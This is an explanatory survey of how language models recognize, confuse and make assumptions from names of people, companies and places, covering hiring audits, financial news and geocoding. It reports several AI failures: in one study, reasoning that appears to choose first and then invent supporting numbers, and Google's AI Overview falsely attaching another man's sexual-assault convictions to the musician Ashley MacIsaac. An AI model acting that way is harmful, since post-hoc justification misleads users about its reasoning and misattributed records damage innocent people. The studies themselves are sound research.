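Models also seem to recognize names much more easily than they recall facts about the entities named. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) studied this in Bielik, a family of Polish language models. Even in the version with 1.5 billion parameters, a simple classifier could tell famous names from invented ones almost perfectly, scoring about 0.99 where guessing scores 0.5. But that version was still far from reliable at answering questions about familiar entities without making up details, and reliability improved steeply up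 to the version with 11 billion parameters. A small model may therefore recognize many names that it can't reliably answer questions about. The comparison slightly exaggerates the gap, because telling celebrities from invented people is about the easiest test of recognition.

The signal was much worse at telling real but obscure entities from invented ones, with scores between 0.65 and 0.82. This matters because most of the people and small companies in ordinary records are obscure. An unfamiliar name is a good reason for a model to look for more information or abstain, but it is poor evidence that the entity doesn't exist. A familiar name doesn't show that the record is about the famous person either, since a bank can have a customer called Michael Jordan.

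Asking a model whether it recognizes a name isn't a reliable way to find out. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew an entity, it leaned toward "yes" even for unknown ones. Newer models make this mistake less often, but in Wang and Song's study, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna still reported recognizing a specific person for 14% to 20% of made-up names.

There may be better information inside the model. Ferrando and colleagues looked for directions that differed between right and wrong answers. In an earlier Gemma chat model, they found one that scored 73.2 on a scale where guessing scores 50. That is too weak to rely on for a single answer, but it means the model had some information about its own likely errors, even when it answered anyway.

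### One entity under several names

Conversely, a model that has learned a fact sometimes fails to produce it because the question uses a different name. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with RedirectQA, which is built from Wikipedia's redirects, the pages that forward readers from one name to another, such as from "NYT" to "The New York Times". The researchers asked about each of 14,672 facts using the title of the entity's article and at least one other name. The right answer for each fact was the same whichever name they used.

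Pythia-12B, one of the models tested, correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. It gave the same wrong answer for the baseball player Stan Coveleski when the question misspelled his surname as "Covaleski". The model may have failed to connect either name with anyone and guessed "actor" because it is a common occupation.

All 13 models in the study sometimes switched between a right and a wrong answer when only the name changed. In a preliminary test on a different set of questions, Pythia-12B did so for 23.7% of the pairs. The type of change made a large difference. Models were most consistent when the names differed only in punctuation, capital letters or accents, less consistent with common errors such as misspellings, and least consistent with pseudonyms, other alternative names and abbreviations. Initials were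 especially hard. Larger models were often, but not always, more consistent.

The article's title wasn't always the best name to use in a question. Pythia-12B answered "baseball" when asked which sport José García Castro played, but correctly answered "soccer" when the question called him Pepillo II. A reader who saw only the first answer would conclude that the model hadn't learned the fact.

These results seem to conflict with those of Yona and colleagues, who found that most misspellings of "Barack Obama", variants of "FBI" and translations of "Paris" activated the same neuron as the usual name. One likely reason is that Obama, the FBI and Paris are so well known that the training text probably contains many variants of their names. Nishida and colleagues also found evidence that models share some knowledge between names. For models with public training data, they counted how often each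 entity appeared in that data under any name and how often under the name used in the question.

For article titles, total mentions of the entity still predicted accuracy after the researchers controlled for mentions of the title itself, but title mentions mostly did not predict accuracy after they controlled for total mentions. For alternative names, both counts usually helped predict accuracy. All of these correlations were below 0.2, so frequency explains only a small part of the differences in accuracy. Still, the correlations are hard to explain if a model learns each name's facts separately. Facts learned under one name seem to carry over partly to others.

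### One name for several entities

When several entities share a name, a model has to work out from the context which one a text means. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) measured how well five models separate such entities internally: GPT-2, two sizes of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B. These models read from left to right, so they normally process a name without the words that follow it. The researchers therefore entered each sentence twice and used the list of numbers for the name's second appearance.

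They then averaged these lists for each entity and found the mentions closest to the average. Each entity received a score from 0 to 1, which was high if nearly all of those mentions referred to that entity and few of its mentions lay elsewhere. The models scored about 0.8 to 0.9 on names that can refer to several entities and 0.66 to 0.8 on entities that have several names.

The model separates things that share a name as it processes the context. At the input to the smaller Llama 2, mentions of Georgia the country and Georgia the US state were mixed together. By layer 8, they were clearly apart, and the model's overall score on ambiguous names had risen from 0.38 to 0.87. The model did worse when the same thing had names with little spelling in common, such as the basketball team Saski Baskonia, which also appears in texts as "Taugrés". The score for such cases was only 0.5.

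These scores show that information about identity is present, but the model may not always use it. Before scoring, Sakata and colleagues reduced each list to 20 numbers by looking for the combinations that best separate the entities. They found that scores fell again in the later layers, perhaps because those layers are used mainly for predicting the next word.

*To Know or Not To Know?* (Sedova, Litschko and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models use this kind of knowledge. The study used 49 names that can refer to a company or to something else, such as Apple, Jaguar, Amazon, Boeing and Patagonia, and six models, from the small Gemma 7B to GPT-4o. The researchers first confirmed that every model could describe both meanings, for example by asking about "fruit Apple" and "company Apple". They then asked each model to group the names by what they had in common. The request didn't favor either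 meaning, so the grouping showed which one the model preferred.

In the main test, they asked for a property that fits only one of the two meanings. Companies have a founding year, for example, while a fruit has a color. An answer counted as correct if the model chose the right meaning, even if it got the year or color wrong. The researchers asked each question with and without a word stating the type of entity. These are the averages for the six models:

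| Wording of the question | Model's preferred meaning | Other meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "the founding year of Apple" | 85.4% | 74.5% |
| "the founding year of company Apple" | 99.0% | 85.1% |

The models chose the right meaning about 85% of the time. Stating the type of entity in the question removed nearly all errors about the preferred meaning, but the models still got about one in seven answers about the other meaning wrong. When asked for the date of birth of "a person Boeing", Mixtral replied that Boeing is a corporation.

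The models usually interpreted a name as its more popular meaning, measured by Wikipedia page views. The pages for the companies Amazon and Nike had over 38 million and 18 million views, respectively. When asked for the gender of "Amazon" or "Nike" without context, no model took the name to mean the figure from Greek mythology. The company Boeing is about one and a half times as popular as its founder, and no model gave the founder's date of birth when asked for Boeing's. For Disney, Tesla and Versace, the person is more popular than the company, and models tended to answer about the person. Geocoding systems similarly tend to choose the larger of two towns with the same name.

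In the question about Amazon, the word "gender" should have outweighed any difference in popularity, because companies don't have one.

The preference was almost absent in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, which scored 87.8% on its preferred meanings and 85.7% on the others, a difference of one name out of 49. The test is small and its models are more than two years old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems.

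The models were also bad at checking their own answers. When the researchers asked them yes-or-no questions about their earlier answers, all six rejected at least some of their own information. GPT-3.5 denied that Walt Disney was born on December 5, 1901, then gave that same date as the correct one. Asking a model to confirm its answer is therefore an unreliable way to detect that it has the wrong entity.

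### Choosing between two entities

Popularity can also influence a model when the names are different and the question is clear. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten open models questions such as whether the Danube or the Nile is longer. The questions covered ten attributes, including building height, city population and stadium capacity. The researchers separately asked each model for the figures, to check whether its choices agreed with them.

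The models' choices between two items often didn't match the numbers they gave for each. They would have been right considerably more often if they had simply compared those numbers. The smallest models, with 1 to 2 billion parameters, did barely better than guessing on the direct comparisons. Lack of knowledge can't explain this, because Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B gave more accurate numbers than some much larger models but chose worse.

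Lehmann and colleagues found three biases. Models favored an entity because of its position in the question, because it was more popular, or because its name was associated with words like "longest" or "tallest". Such cues are often right in real life, since Mount Everest is famous precisely because it is the highest mountain. To separate the cues from knowledge, the researchers selected questions so that each cue pointed to the right answer exactly half the time, independently of the other cues and of whether the model's own numbers were right. They then calculated

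risk ratio = accuracy when the cue points to the right answer ÷ accuracy when it points to the wrong one

A ratio of 1 means that the cue makes no difference. A ratio of 1.2 could mean that a model is right 60% of the time when the more popular entity is the correct answer and 50% of the time when it isn't. The effect of popularity was modest, with ratios between about 1.1 and 1.25, and the ratios for word associations were between 1.05 and 1.15. Position, meaning which name came first, had the largest effect of the three, with a ratio of almost 2 for the smallest Qwen3 model.

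Larger models had the same biases but used their own numbers more. In the largest ones, having the right numbers raised accuracy by a factor of about 1.5. Models with 32 billion parameters also relied on their numbers mainly when these were accurate or far apart, and on the cues when the numbers were uncertain. This is close to good reasoning, because a weak cue is better than nothing when the evidence is poor. The smallest models made almost no such distinction, and a simple formula using only the cues predicted their choices better than their own numbers did.

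Letting the Qwen3 models reason step by step before answering raised their accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points and increased how often their choices agreed with their numbers by a similar amount. Agreement was still not nearly perfect, even though a model can write down both numbers and compare them. The researchers read some of the reasoning and found that the model often seemed to choose first and then produce numbers to support its choice. Sometimes it also gave different numbers from those it had given when asked directly.

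Stronger models have similar difficulties with people who resemble each other. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, selected pairs of scientists with very similar profiles. For each pair, they wrote a description that fits both scientists and added one fact that rules out one of them. The model had to choose the right scientist given the two names and the description. It could not search the web, so it had to recall the relevant facts from the names. These are the error rates on 2,925 questions:

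| Model | Little or no reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2% | 10.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% | 10.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5% | 3.1% |

Gemini helped write the questions, so its low error rate may not be comparable with the other models' rates. Extra reasoning helped Claude and DeepSeek a lot, GPT slightly, and Gemini not at all.

Many of the errors were not due to missing knowledge. Hu and colleagues also asked about the decisive fact separately for each scientist. With little reasoning, Claude answered both questions correctly for 76% of the pairs, but still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those pairs. These wrong choices made up 61% of its errors.

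Hu and colleagues trace such errors to how often training text links a name with an attribute. In their example, a model must choose whether Albert Einstein or Enrico Fermi fits a description of a physicist who did *not* formulate special relativity. The mention of relativity may lead the model to choose Einstein even though the description rules him out. Under Bayes' rule, a decisive fact should settle the choice whatever the prior odds, but the model gives the word "not" too little weight, so the strong prior odds for Einstein outweigh the evidence.

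Models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the better-known one, which is the opposite of what a simple preference for famous people would produce. GPT-5.2 with more reasoning was wrong 8.2% of the time in those cases and 13.5% of the time otherwise, and the difference went the same way in every other setting. Hu and colleagues conclude that the errors come from specific associations, such as those between a scientist and an award or institution, rather than from fame in general. They couldn't confirm this directly because the companies don't disclose their training data.

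This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier findings on popularity. The decisive fact in these questions rules out the wrong scientist, and a famous scientist is probably easier to rule out because the model has learned more facts about them. Fame could therefore bias a model toward an entity while also making it more likely that the model has the facts to correct that bias. In Sedova and colleagues' test, the popular meaning wasn't easier to rule out in this way. Lehmann and colleagues separated the two effects by balancing their questions for whether the model had the right numbers, and still found a modest preference for the popular entity.

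The wrong choices were also hard to detect from the outside. Hu and colleagues tried several standard methods on Llama 3.1 8B, including checks of whether it gave the same answer when asked repeatedly. The methods based on the model's uncertainty scored at most 0.58, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, because the model was often confident when it was wrong. Putting both scientists' profiles in the prompt did reduce errors. The four commercial models then made none in six of the eight settings, and the highest error rate fell from 37.2% to 3.4%.

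## What models assume about people and companies from their names

A model has learned nothing about most of the people it deals with. If a user introduces herself as Ayşe, it can only guess from the name that she is a woman and probably Turkish, much as BERT guessed that an actor called Ceccaldi spoke Italian. The guess may well be right, but that doesn't settle whether the model should act on it, for example when it recommends a breakfast or assesses a job application.

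### How a user's name changes a chatbot's advice

*Presumed Cultural Identity* (Pawar, Arora and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by OpenAI that a user's name is the most common single thing chatbots store in memory. To test how models use names, Pawar, Arora and colleagues took 30 popular first names for each of 30 countries, including Brazil, Finland, Iran and Japan, from a dataset of Facebook users. Each prompt gave a name ("My name is ...") and asked for everyday advice, such as what to eat for breakfast or which traditional events to plan for a wedding. They ran the full test on four open models and a smaller version on GPT-4o mini.

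Another model then judged whether each answer leaned toward a particular country. An answer counted as Japanese, for example, if its first suggestion was specifically Japanese, or if it began with general suggestions and then kept returning to Japan. On 300 answers that two people had also labeled, the judge was right 95% of the time. Models lean toward some countries even without a name, most often Japan and India, so the researchers calculated

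effect of the name = share of answers leaning toward a country when the name comes from there − share leaning toward it when there is no name

With Llama 3.1 8B, Korean and Russian names raised the share of suggestions from the matching country by 40 to 50 percentage points. East Asian, Russian and Indian names had the strongest effects overall. Irish, Brazilian and Filipino names had little effect, and with some models they made suggestions from those countries less common than when no name was given.

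Individual names also differed widely, and most affected few answers. Daisuke led to 133 answers that leaned toward Japan, and Pooja led to 115 that leaned toward India. James had the highest count of any American name, at 54, and Nicole had the highest of any Canadian name, at 8.

Some names are common in several countries. When the user was called James, 12.2% of answers leaned toward the United States and 0.6% toward Canada. A model that knows only the name should favor the United States, because more people called James live there. But the United States has only about eight times as many people as Canada, and the models leaned toward it about 20 times as often. Unless James is much rarer in Canada, the models favored the United States far more than the number of people with that name would justify.

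The study had no real users to compare the answers with, so it measured how often models adapt to a name, not how often they are wrong. A user called Daisuke may welcome Japanese suggestions, but the model has to guess correctly both that he lives in Japan and that he wants advice to match. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of users called Daisuke live in Japan, and that half of those want Japanese food when they ask an open question about breakfast. A model that assumes both would be right about the country for 80% of users called Daisuke, but right about both the country and the food for only 40%.

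Pawar and colleagues recommend showing users what a model has assumed so that they can correct it. This seems a good solution for a question about breakfast, where a wrong guess does little harm and the user can see the answer. It would help job applicants less, because they usually can't see what a screening system has assumed about them.

### Changing only the name on an application

Economists have long tested employers by sending them made-up applications that differ only in the applicant's name. Researchers now do the same with language models. The early results resembled those for human employers. *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions?* (2024) analyzed over 2 million emails in which models told applicants whether they had got a job, and concluded that the models tended to favor White applicants.

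Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, found that the direction has since changed. They created pairs of fictitious applicants for about 6,000 real entry-level jobs in the United States. The two applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a typically Black name and the other a typically White one. The researchers asked 14 models whether to invite each applicant to a phone interview, and ran a similar comparison of male and female names. These are the gaps in invitation rates for five of the models, in percentage points:

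| Model | White minus Black | Male minus female |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, was also the only one that favored White names. Its gap was larger than the 1.6-point gap a field experiment found at large American companies. Of the 13 newer models, nine favored Black names, by up to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. Most of the newer models also favored women, by as much as 5.8 points for Claude 3 Haiku. Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in how companies train models after the initial text-prediction stage caused the reversal. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, and one model is weak evidence about 2023 models in general.

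A small average gap can hide larger effects on individuals. In 3,643 of 24,024 pairs, or 15%, Llama 3.1 8B gave one applicant an interview and denied the other, although only their names differed. Most of these differences canceled out, leaving an average gap of 3 points. Some may be random, since models can give different answers to the same prompt even at settings meant to prevent this.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found that names had little or no effect on the judgments of five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They put 40 names on otherwise identical job applications, credit files and emergency-room cases. The models rated each case from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision on it, and ranked it in a group of four. None of 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the number of tests.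 Ratings for Black names were about 0.05 points higher than for White names, which could be a small real effect. When the models ranked a group, being listed first helped a candidate at least as much as any name did.

Finding no bias means little if a test couldn't have detected it, so Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial bias in some of the rankings to check their method. It reliably detected large biases, but not ones as small as those that earlier studies disagree about. With extra data, they ruled out a ranking penalty for Black applicants in hiring as large as the biggest one reported in an earlier study of charitable aid. They could not rule out a penalty of that size in lending or medicine.

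In the simplest version of the test, the researchers gave the models four copies of one application that differed only in the name. The models always ranked them equal, and when asked afterwards what the request was for, they called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They also tied copies that differed only in a hobby, so the ties don't prove that the models were hiding a preference. Still, ranking otherwise identical applications doesn't show how a model would rank real ones. The researchers got their ranking results from applications of varying quality, where the models mentioned a fairness test only 2% of the time.

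Larger gaps can appear when the prompt is more realistic. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Karvonen and Marks in which adding realistic context produced interview-rate gaps of up to 12 points in favor of Black and female candidates. Gao's team used short prompts and turned off the models' reasoning where they could, as did Vohra and Ravikiran, so neither set of results necessarily applies to every hiring system.

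The direction of a gap can also depend on what the model has to decide. Keita and colleagues had five mostly older models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, and the male versions got estimates 1.0% to 2.8% higher than the female versions. The two versions had the same work history, education and skills, but different names, titles and pronouns, and they described men with words like "decisive" and women with words like "empathetic". When the researchers kept the descriptions the same, three of four models still gave higher estimates for the male name, title and pronouns when acting as an ordinary recruiter, but only one of the four did when acting as a senior expert. A company that checked only interview invitations could therefore miss a bias in pay.

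A name is an imperfect way to test for racial bias because it suggests other things too. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that act on applications, notes that Hispanic names don't isolate ethnicity, because people may also take them to mean that someone was born abroad. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports that Tonneau and colleagues ran 14.8 million prompts and found that different cues for the same group had only partly overlapping effects on models' answers. Even the direction of the measured bias could depend on the cue.

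Comparing two names also misses any effect they share. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) included résumés without a name and found that some models scored résumés lower when they had a name, while others scored them higher.

### Accurate guesses can still be unfair

Hiring audits show whether a model treats people equally, but not whether its guesses about them are accurate, because the applicants are invented and nobody can find out how well they would have done the job. In principle, a name could predict something relevant that the résumé leaves out. Economists call judging an individual by the average of a group "statistical discrimination."

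Such a judgment can be unfair even if the average is correct. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of employees with one group of names stay for at least two years, compared with 50% of those with another. A model that gives these probabilities is perfectly calibrated. But an employer who uses it to choose between two otherwise identical applicants, one from each group, will pick the one from the first group every time. The 10-point difference then decides who gets the job, although half of the rejected applicants would have stayed.

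The mistakes also affect the same people repeatedly. If a guess based on a name is right 80% of the time, it is wrong for one person in five, and it is wrong for that person in every conversation and every application. Immigrants' children and people who took a spouse's surname are especially likely to be misjudged this way. A calibration score doesn't show this because it averages over everyone.

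Using names is not always unfair. The CFPB guesses borrowers' ethnicity from their surnames and addresses to detect discrimination, which mainly requires the guesses to be right about large groups. A chatbot that ignores its user's name can also still favor some cultures. When asked about breakfast, the models in the study by Pawar and colleagues leaned toward Japanese and Indian suggestions by default. Adapting to a name seems reasonable when it helps the person who has it and a mistake is easy to correct.

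Hiring is different because an advantage for one applicant is a disadvantage for another. Gao and colleagues argue that a screening system that favors either group fails to treat people equally. A model with a small preference for Black applicants gives it to anyone whose name suggests they are Black, whether or not they have faced discrimination, and the size of the preference varies between models. This weakens the argument that the preference makes up for discrimination elsewhere. Better statistics on names wouldn't settle the disagreement, because it is about what fairness requires.

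Collecting better evidence about individuals helps with both accuracy and fairness. If an employer has the results of a relevant skills test, an applicant's name adds less predictive information, and the employer has less excuse for using it.

### Removing company names from financial news

Accuracy is easier to study on its own with companies than with people, because fairness matters less and researchers can compare a model's judgment of a news story with what happened to the share price.

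Investors usually test whether a model can judge news by running it on old stories, but the model's training data may include what happened next. Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, give the example of a headline reporting that Google will announce its third-quarter 2019 results tomorrow. This is neither good nor bad news. A model might still rate it as bad because its training data included the poor results, which is an example of look-ahead bias. Or it might rate it as good because its training data showed that Google generally did well that year. Glasserman and Lin call this influence of general knowledge about the company the distraction effect.

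To measure these effects, they replaced companies' names and well-known products in headlines with "Blahblahblah". They asked GPT-3.5 whether each headline was good or bad for the share price, then calculated the return from buying shares after good news and betting against them after bad news. If removing the name leaves the rest of the message intact, then

return with names − return without names = look-ahead bias + distraction effect

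Knowing the future can only raise the return, so look-ahead bias can't be negative. The distraction effect can go either way. These are the average daily returns in basis points, or hundredths of a percent, before trading costs:

| Headlines | Period | With names | Without names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collected from the web | Covered by training | 25.1 | 31.0 |
| Thomson Reuters | Covered by training | 10.7 | 13.8 |
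| Collected from the web | After training | 16.3 | 11.1 |
| Thomson Reuters | After training | 6.1 | 12.2 |

In the period covered by its training, GPT-3.5 did better without the names, which is surprising because knowing what happened next should have helped it then. For the web headlines, returns were 25.1 basis points a day with the names and 31.0 without them. Since look-ahead bias is at least zero, the distraction effect must have lowered returns by at least about 6 basis points a day. The evidence is only moderately strong, because only one of the four differences, the one for Thomson Reuters headlines in the training period, was significant at the 5% level.

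GPT-3.5 also seemed overconfident when it saw a company's name. For web headlines from the training period, when it was wrong with the name and neutral without it, the wrong calls lost 242 basis points on average. When it was neutral with the name and wrong without it, they lost 97 on average.

Removing a company's name from an article may not hide its identity, because a story about a new iPhone is obviously about Apple. In 2025, Engelberg and colleagues introduced a more thorough method called entity neutering. One model masks identifying terms and rewrites the text, repeating this until a second model can't name the company. A University of Chile abstract for a talk by William Mullins describes a test on more than 500,000 news articles. After neutering, models identified the company no more often than by chance. Among the articles whose company stayed hidden, the model gave the same judgment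 of whether the news was good or bad before and after neutering in over 90% of cases, and the two versions predicted returns about equally well.

The abstract treats any remaining difference in predictive power as an upper limit on look-ahead bias. This holds only if knowledge of the company doesn't otherwise make the predictions worse. Glasserman and Lin found a negative difference, which can't be an upper limit because look-ahead bias is at least zero.

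However, a model sometimes needs a company's name to understand the news. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that announces 10,000 layoffs. This is probably a bad sign for a struggling retailer, but it may be good news for the shareholders of a very profitable technology company. If a researcher replaces the names and numbers with placeholders, the two announcements look the same.

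Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini transcripts of companies' calls with investors and had it estimate the risk that each company's credit rating would be downgraded within a year. All the calls in the main test took place after the model's training data ended, so the data couldn't have included the outcomes. The model's estimates were still better with the original transcripts than with anonymized ones, and the anonymized estimates added no significant information to the original ones. This is good evidence that anonymizing a text removes useful information as well as keeping a model from recalling what happened later.

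To find out how this happens, they had the model score ten risk factors and quote the passage supporting each score. About 41% of the loss in predictive power arose because the model chose different evidence or no longer found any, and the other 59% because it read the same passage differently once the details were gone. The procedure also hid numbers, dates and places, so the names were not solely responsible. Restoring only the numbers and dates, or only the names of companies and people, recovered more of the loss than restoring only the places.

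Removing names helped GPT-3.5 and hurt GPT-4o mini. Text length doesn't seem to explain the difference, because Wu and colleagues got similar results with short headlines. Newer models may be better at using what they know about a company, or the difference may come from the numbers, which Glasserman and Lin left in place.

Studies also disagree about the size of look-ahead bias. Wu and colleagues found little sign of it when they compared calls from before and after the end of the training data. ABFER's *Discussion* (2026), a set of slides about another study, reports a clear effect for stock news. The link between the model's forecasts and actual returns was about a third stronger when a measure of look-ahead bias was one standard deviation higher. This effect disappeared for news published after the training period.

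Li, Wang and Ma (2026) propose a method that leaves the company's name in the text but weakens the influence of remembered outcomes while the model writes its answer. The adjustment depends on the company and the date. If the method works as intended, a model could use the fact that a company is a struggling retailer without using its memory of how the shares later performed.

### A musician with another man's criminal record

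In December 2025, the Sipekne'katik First Nation, a community north of Halifax in Canada, canceled a concert by the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac after its leaders read online that he had convictions for sexual assault and internet luring. These false claims came from Google's AI Overview, the AI-written summary that often appears above search results. The Globe and Mail's *Fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has show cancelled over Google AI-generated misinformation* (2025) reported that the summary had mixed MacIsaac's biography with that of another man with the same last name, apparently from Newfoundland and Labrador. The summary also said that MacIsaac was on the national sex offender registry, according to a Canadian Press story published by CKOM. The First Nation later apologized to him.

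The system attached one person's criminal record to another, the same kind of mistake as a credit report that lists a stranger's debts. It didn't infer the record from what people with that name are usually like, as a chatbot does when it guesses a user's nationality. Group statistics can't justify the mistake, because they don't show which individual the articles were about.

A shared last name is very weak evidence that two people are the same person. If 2,000 people in a region have the name and nothing else is known, the chance that an article about one of them is about any particular person is 1 in 2,000. Fame may have made the mix-up more likely, since models tend to interpret an ambiguous name as its best-known meaning, but it isn't clear from the news reports whether that happened here. A first name, an age or a home town could have shown that these were two different people.

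Because of the possible harm, the system also needed to be much more certain than it would for a breakfast suggestion. If a false accusation does 1,000 times as much harm as a true statement does good, a system should make the statement only when more than 99.9% sure. Otherwise it should leave the claim out or say that the articles may be about someone else.

A Google spokesperson said the company uses cases where its features "misinterpret web content or miss some context" to improve its systems (The Fader, *Musician says Google AI falsely accused him of sexual assault*, 2026). MacIsaac sued Google for $1.5 million in February 2026, arguing that it was liable because it had created and published the summary itself. He ended the lawsuit on July 29 (Powless, *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*, 2026), so the case won't settle who is responsible when an AI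 summary confuses two people.

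## Turning place names into locations

Geocoding turns a place name or address into a location on the map. Health agencies need it to follow outbreaks through news reports, and aid organizations need it to decide from field reports where to send help. Different places can share a name, and software that confuses them can put an event on the wrong continent.

### The four steps and how each can fail

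A program that geocodes text usually finds the toponyms (place names), looks each one up in a gazetteer (a database of place names with coordinates and other facts), ranks the matching entries, and returns the coordinates of the top-ranked one. Names can cause errors at every step.

Finding place names in a text is a form of named-entity recognition, so people called Madrid cause errors here too. "Washington" can be a person, and "Patagonia" can be a company. Even a genuine place name may not show where something happened. "The US Embassy in Nairobi" contains two place names, but the embassy is only in Nairobi. *Large Language Models for Geolocation Extraction in Humanitarian Crisis Response* (Cafferata, Demarco and colleagues, 2025) tested models on this distinction. GPT-5 found 99% of the names that referred to actual locations, but 13% of the names it marked did not refer to an actual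 location.

The lookup can fail because it compares spellings. In the same study, an older rule-based program placed the "central Mediterranean" in the Philippine city of Davao, probably because the gazetteer GeoNames lists "central" as an alternative name for Davao. It also placed "Dar-fur" in Dar es Salaam, Tanzania. If the right place is missing from the gazetteer, the program can choose one with a similar name instead. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Geolocating Colonial Virginia Land Grants* (Mioduski, 2025) describes a program that was trying to locate St. Paul's Parish, an Anglican parish in central Virginia. It extracted "St. Paul" and used GeoNames to look up the name, which returned the modern town of Saint Paul, about 400 km away.

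When a place name matches several entries, many programs choose the place with the largest population. This is a crude use of a base rate, since texts mention large places more often than small ones. The method resembles language models' general preference for better-known entities. It fails most often in local news.

The last step, assigning coordinates, can make a vague answer look exact. A county or a sea has no single location, so programs often return a central point. One of Mioduski's simple baselines returned the center of the county named in a land grant. For 7 of 43 grants, it found no county and returned the center of Virginia instead, to four decimal places, which implies a precision of about 11 meters. The answer didn't indicate that the program had failed to find the county.

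### How many places share a name

*Do We Still Need Gazetteers in the Era of LLMs?* (Horde-Vo, Duckham and He, 2026) reports that 8,745 of the 51,249 places in a worldwide gazetteer, or 17.1%, shared a name with at least one other place. Ten countries accounted for about half of them.

Shared names were unusually common in the United States, where 1,779 of 3,200 entries (55.6%) had the same name as another American entry, compared with 20.8% in the Philippines and 9.3% in Brazil. Even so, American entries made up only about a fifth of the 8,745 entries with shared names worldwide.

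The 17.1% probably understates the problem for ordinary text, because the gazetteer leaves out most small towns and villages. It goes only two administrative levels below the country, which in the United States means counties. GeoNames has about 25 million names. *Geo-Semantic-Parsing* (Nizzoli, Avvenuti and colleagues, 2020) reports that a GeoNames search for "Rome" returned 5,331 records on six continents.

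### A burst water main in Paris

Suppose a program receives one sentence from an invented news story: "A burst water main closed two schools in Paris on Tuesday." About 2.1 million people live in Paris, France, about 25,000 in Paris, Texas, and about 10,000 in Paris, Kentucky. Without more context, the best guess is Paris, France.

The next sentence is "Bourbon County officials told residents to boil tap water." Paris, Kentucky, is the seat of Bourbon County. If population is a rough guide to how often each place appears in the news, the prior odds are 210 to 1 for France. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one in ten stories about the Kentucky town mentions Bourbon County, compared with one in 100,000 stories about the French capital. The likelihood ratio is then 10,000 in favor of Kentucky. The posterior odds are 10,000 to 210, which gives Kentucky a 98% chance if France is the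 only alternative.

A program that always picks the largest Paris would still answer France. One that first works out the country would rule out France, but it also needs the county. If it just picked the largest Paris in the United States, it would choose the one in Texas, more than 1,000 km from the burst pipe.

The prior odds also depend on who published the story, just as the odds for "Logistics" differed between the port and the national register. In a Kentucky newspaper, "Paris" often means the Kentucky town, so the program should give that town more weight even before it reads the second sentence. If the program has only the first sentence and doesn't know the publisher, it should answer France with limited confidence or ask for the source.

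### Why 161 kilometers is too far

Researchers usually count an answer as correct if it is within 161 km, or 100 miles, of the true location:

accuracy at 161 km = answers within 161 km of the true location ÷ all answers

Horde-Vo and colleagues trace the measure to a 2010 study on locating Twitter users. The measure catches most cases where a program picks a place with the same name in another state or country, and it doesn't penalize a program much if its gazetteer uses a slightly different central point for a large city.

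A geocoder's answer can be up to 161 km off and still be scored as correct. A circle with that radius covers about 81,000 square kilometers, nearly the size of Austria. An ambulance sent to the edge of that circle by mistake would need about two hours to drive back to the center at 80 km/h. An aid convoy could end up on the wrong side of a border or a flooded river.

A system could realistically confuse nearby places. *DisasterTD* (2026) locates disaster photos by matching them with satellite images of the places that a name in the photo could refer to. The wrong candidates for the ambiguous name "Little Buddy" were 9.6 and 17.9 km from the true location, and those for "Crawford 3100" were 9 and 13 km away. All four would count as correct under the 161 km threshold, and also under the stricter 50 km threshold that Nizzoli and colleagues chose as more suitable for practical use.

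The measure can also make a program with little information look good. Mioduski's county-center baseline had a median error of 70.5 km, so at least half of its answers would pass, although fewer than 5% were within 10 km.

Reporting accuracy at several distances is more informative than reporting it at one. *Georeferencing complex relative locality descriptions with large language models* (2025) trained a language model to locate descriptions of places in New Zealand. The model placed 70% of them within 10 km of the correct location, 25% within 1 km and 8% within 100 meters. The median error was 3.6 km but the mean was 42 km, so a few answers must have been very far off. Someone planning a rescue would need to know about both the typical error and the rare large ones.

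### Better models and better lookups

One way to improve geocoding is to have a language model resolve the ambiguity before the lookup. Hu, Kersten and colleagues (2024) trained small open models to do this in *Toponym resolution leveraging lightweight and open-source large language models and geo-knowledge*. For the story about the water main, such a model would write something like "Paris, Kentucky, United States", which an ordinary geocoder would then look up. According to Mioduski, one version got 90% of answers within 161 km of the correct location on one collection of texts and 98% on an easier one. Combining the model with geocoders did 7 to 17 percentage points better than using either alone. Hu, Kersten and Klan (2025) later reported an 8% gain over the best earlier method, in which seven programs voted on the answer.

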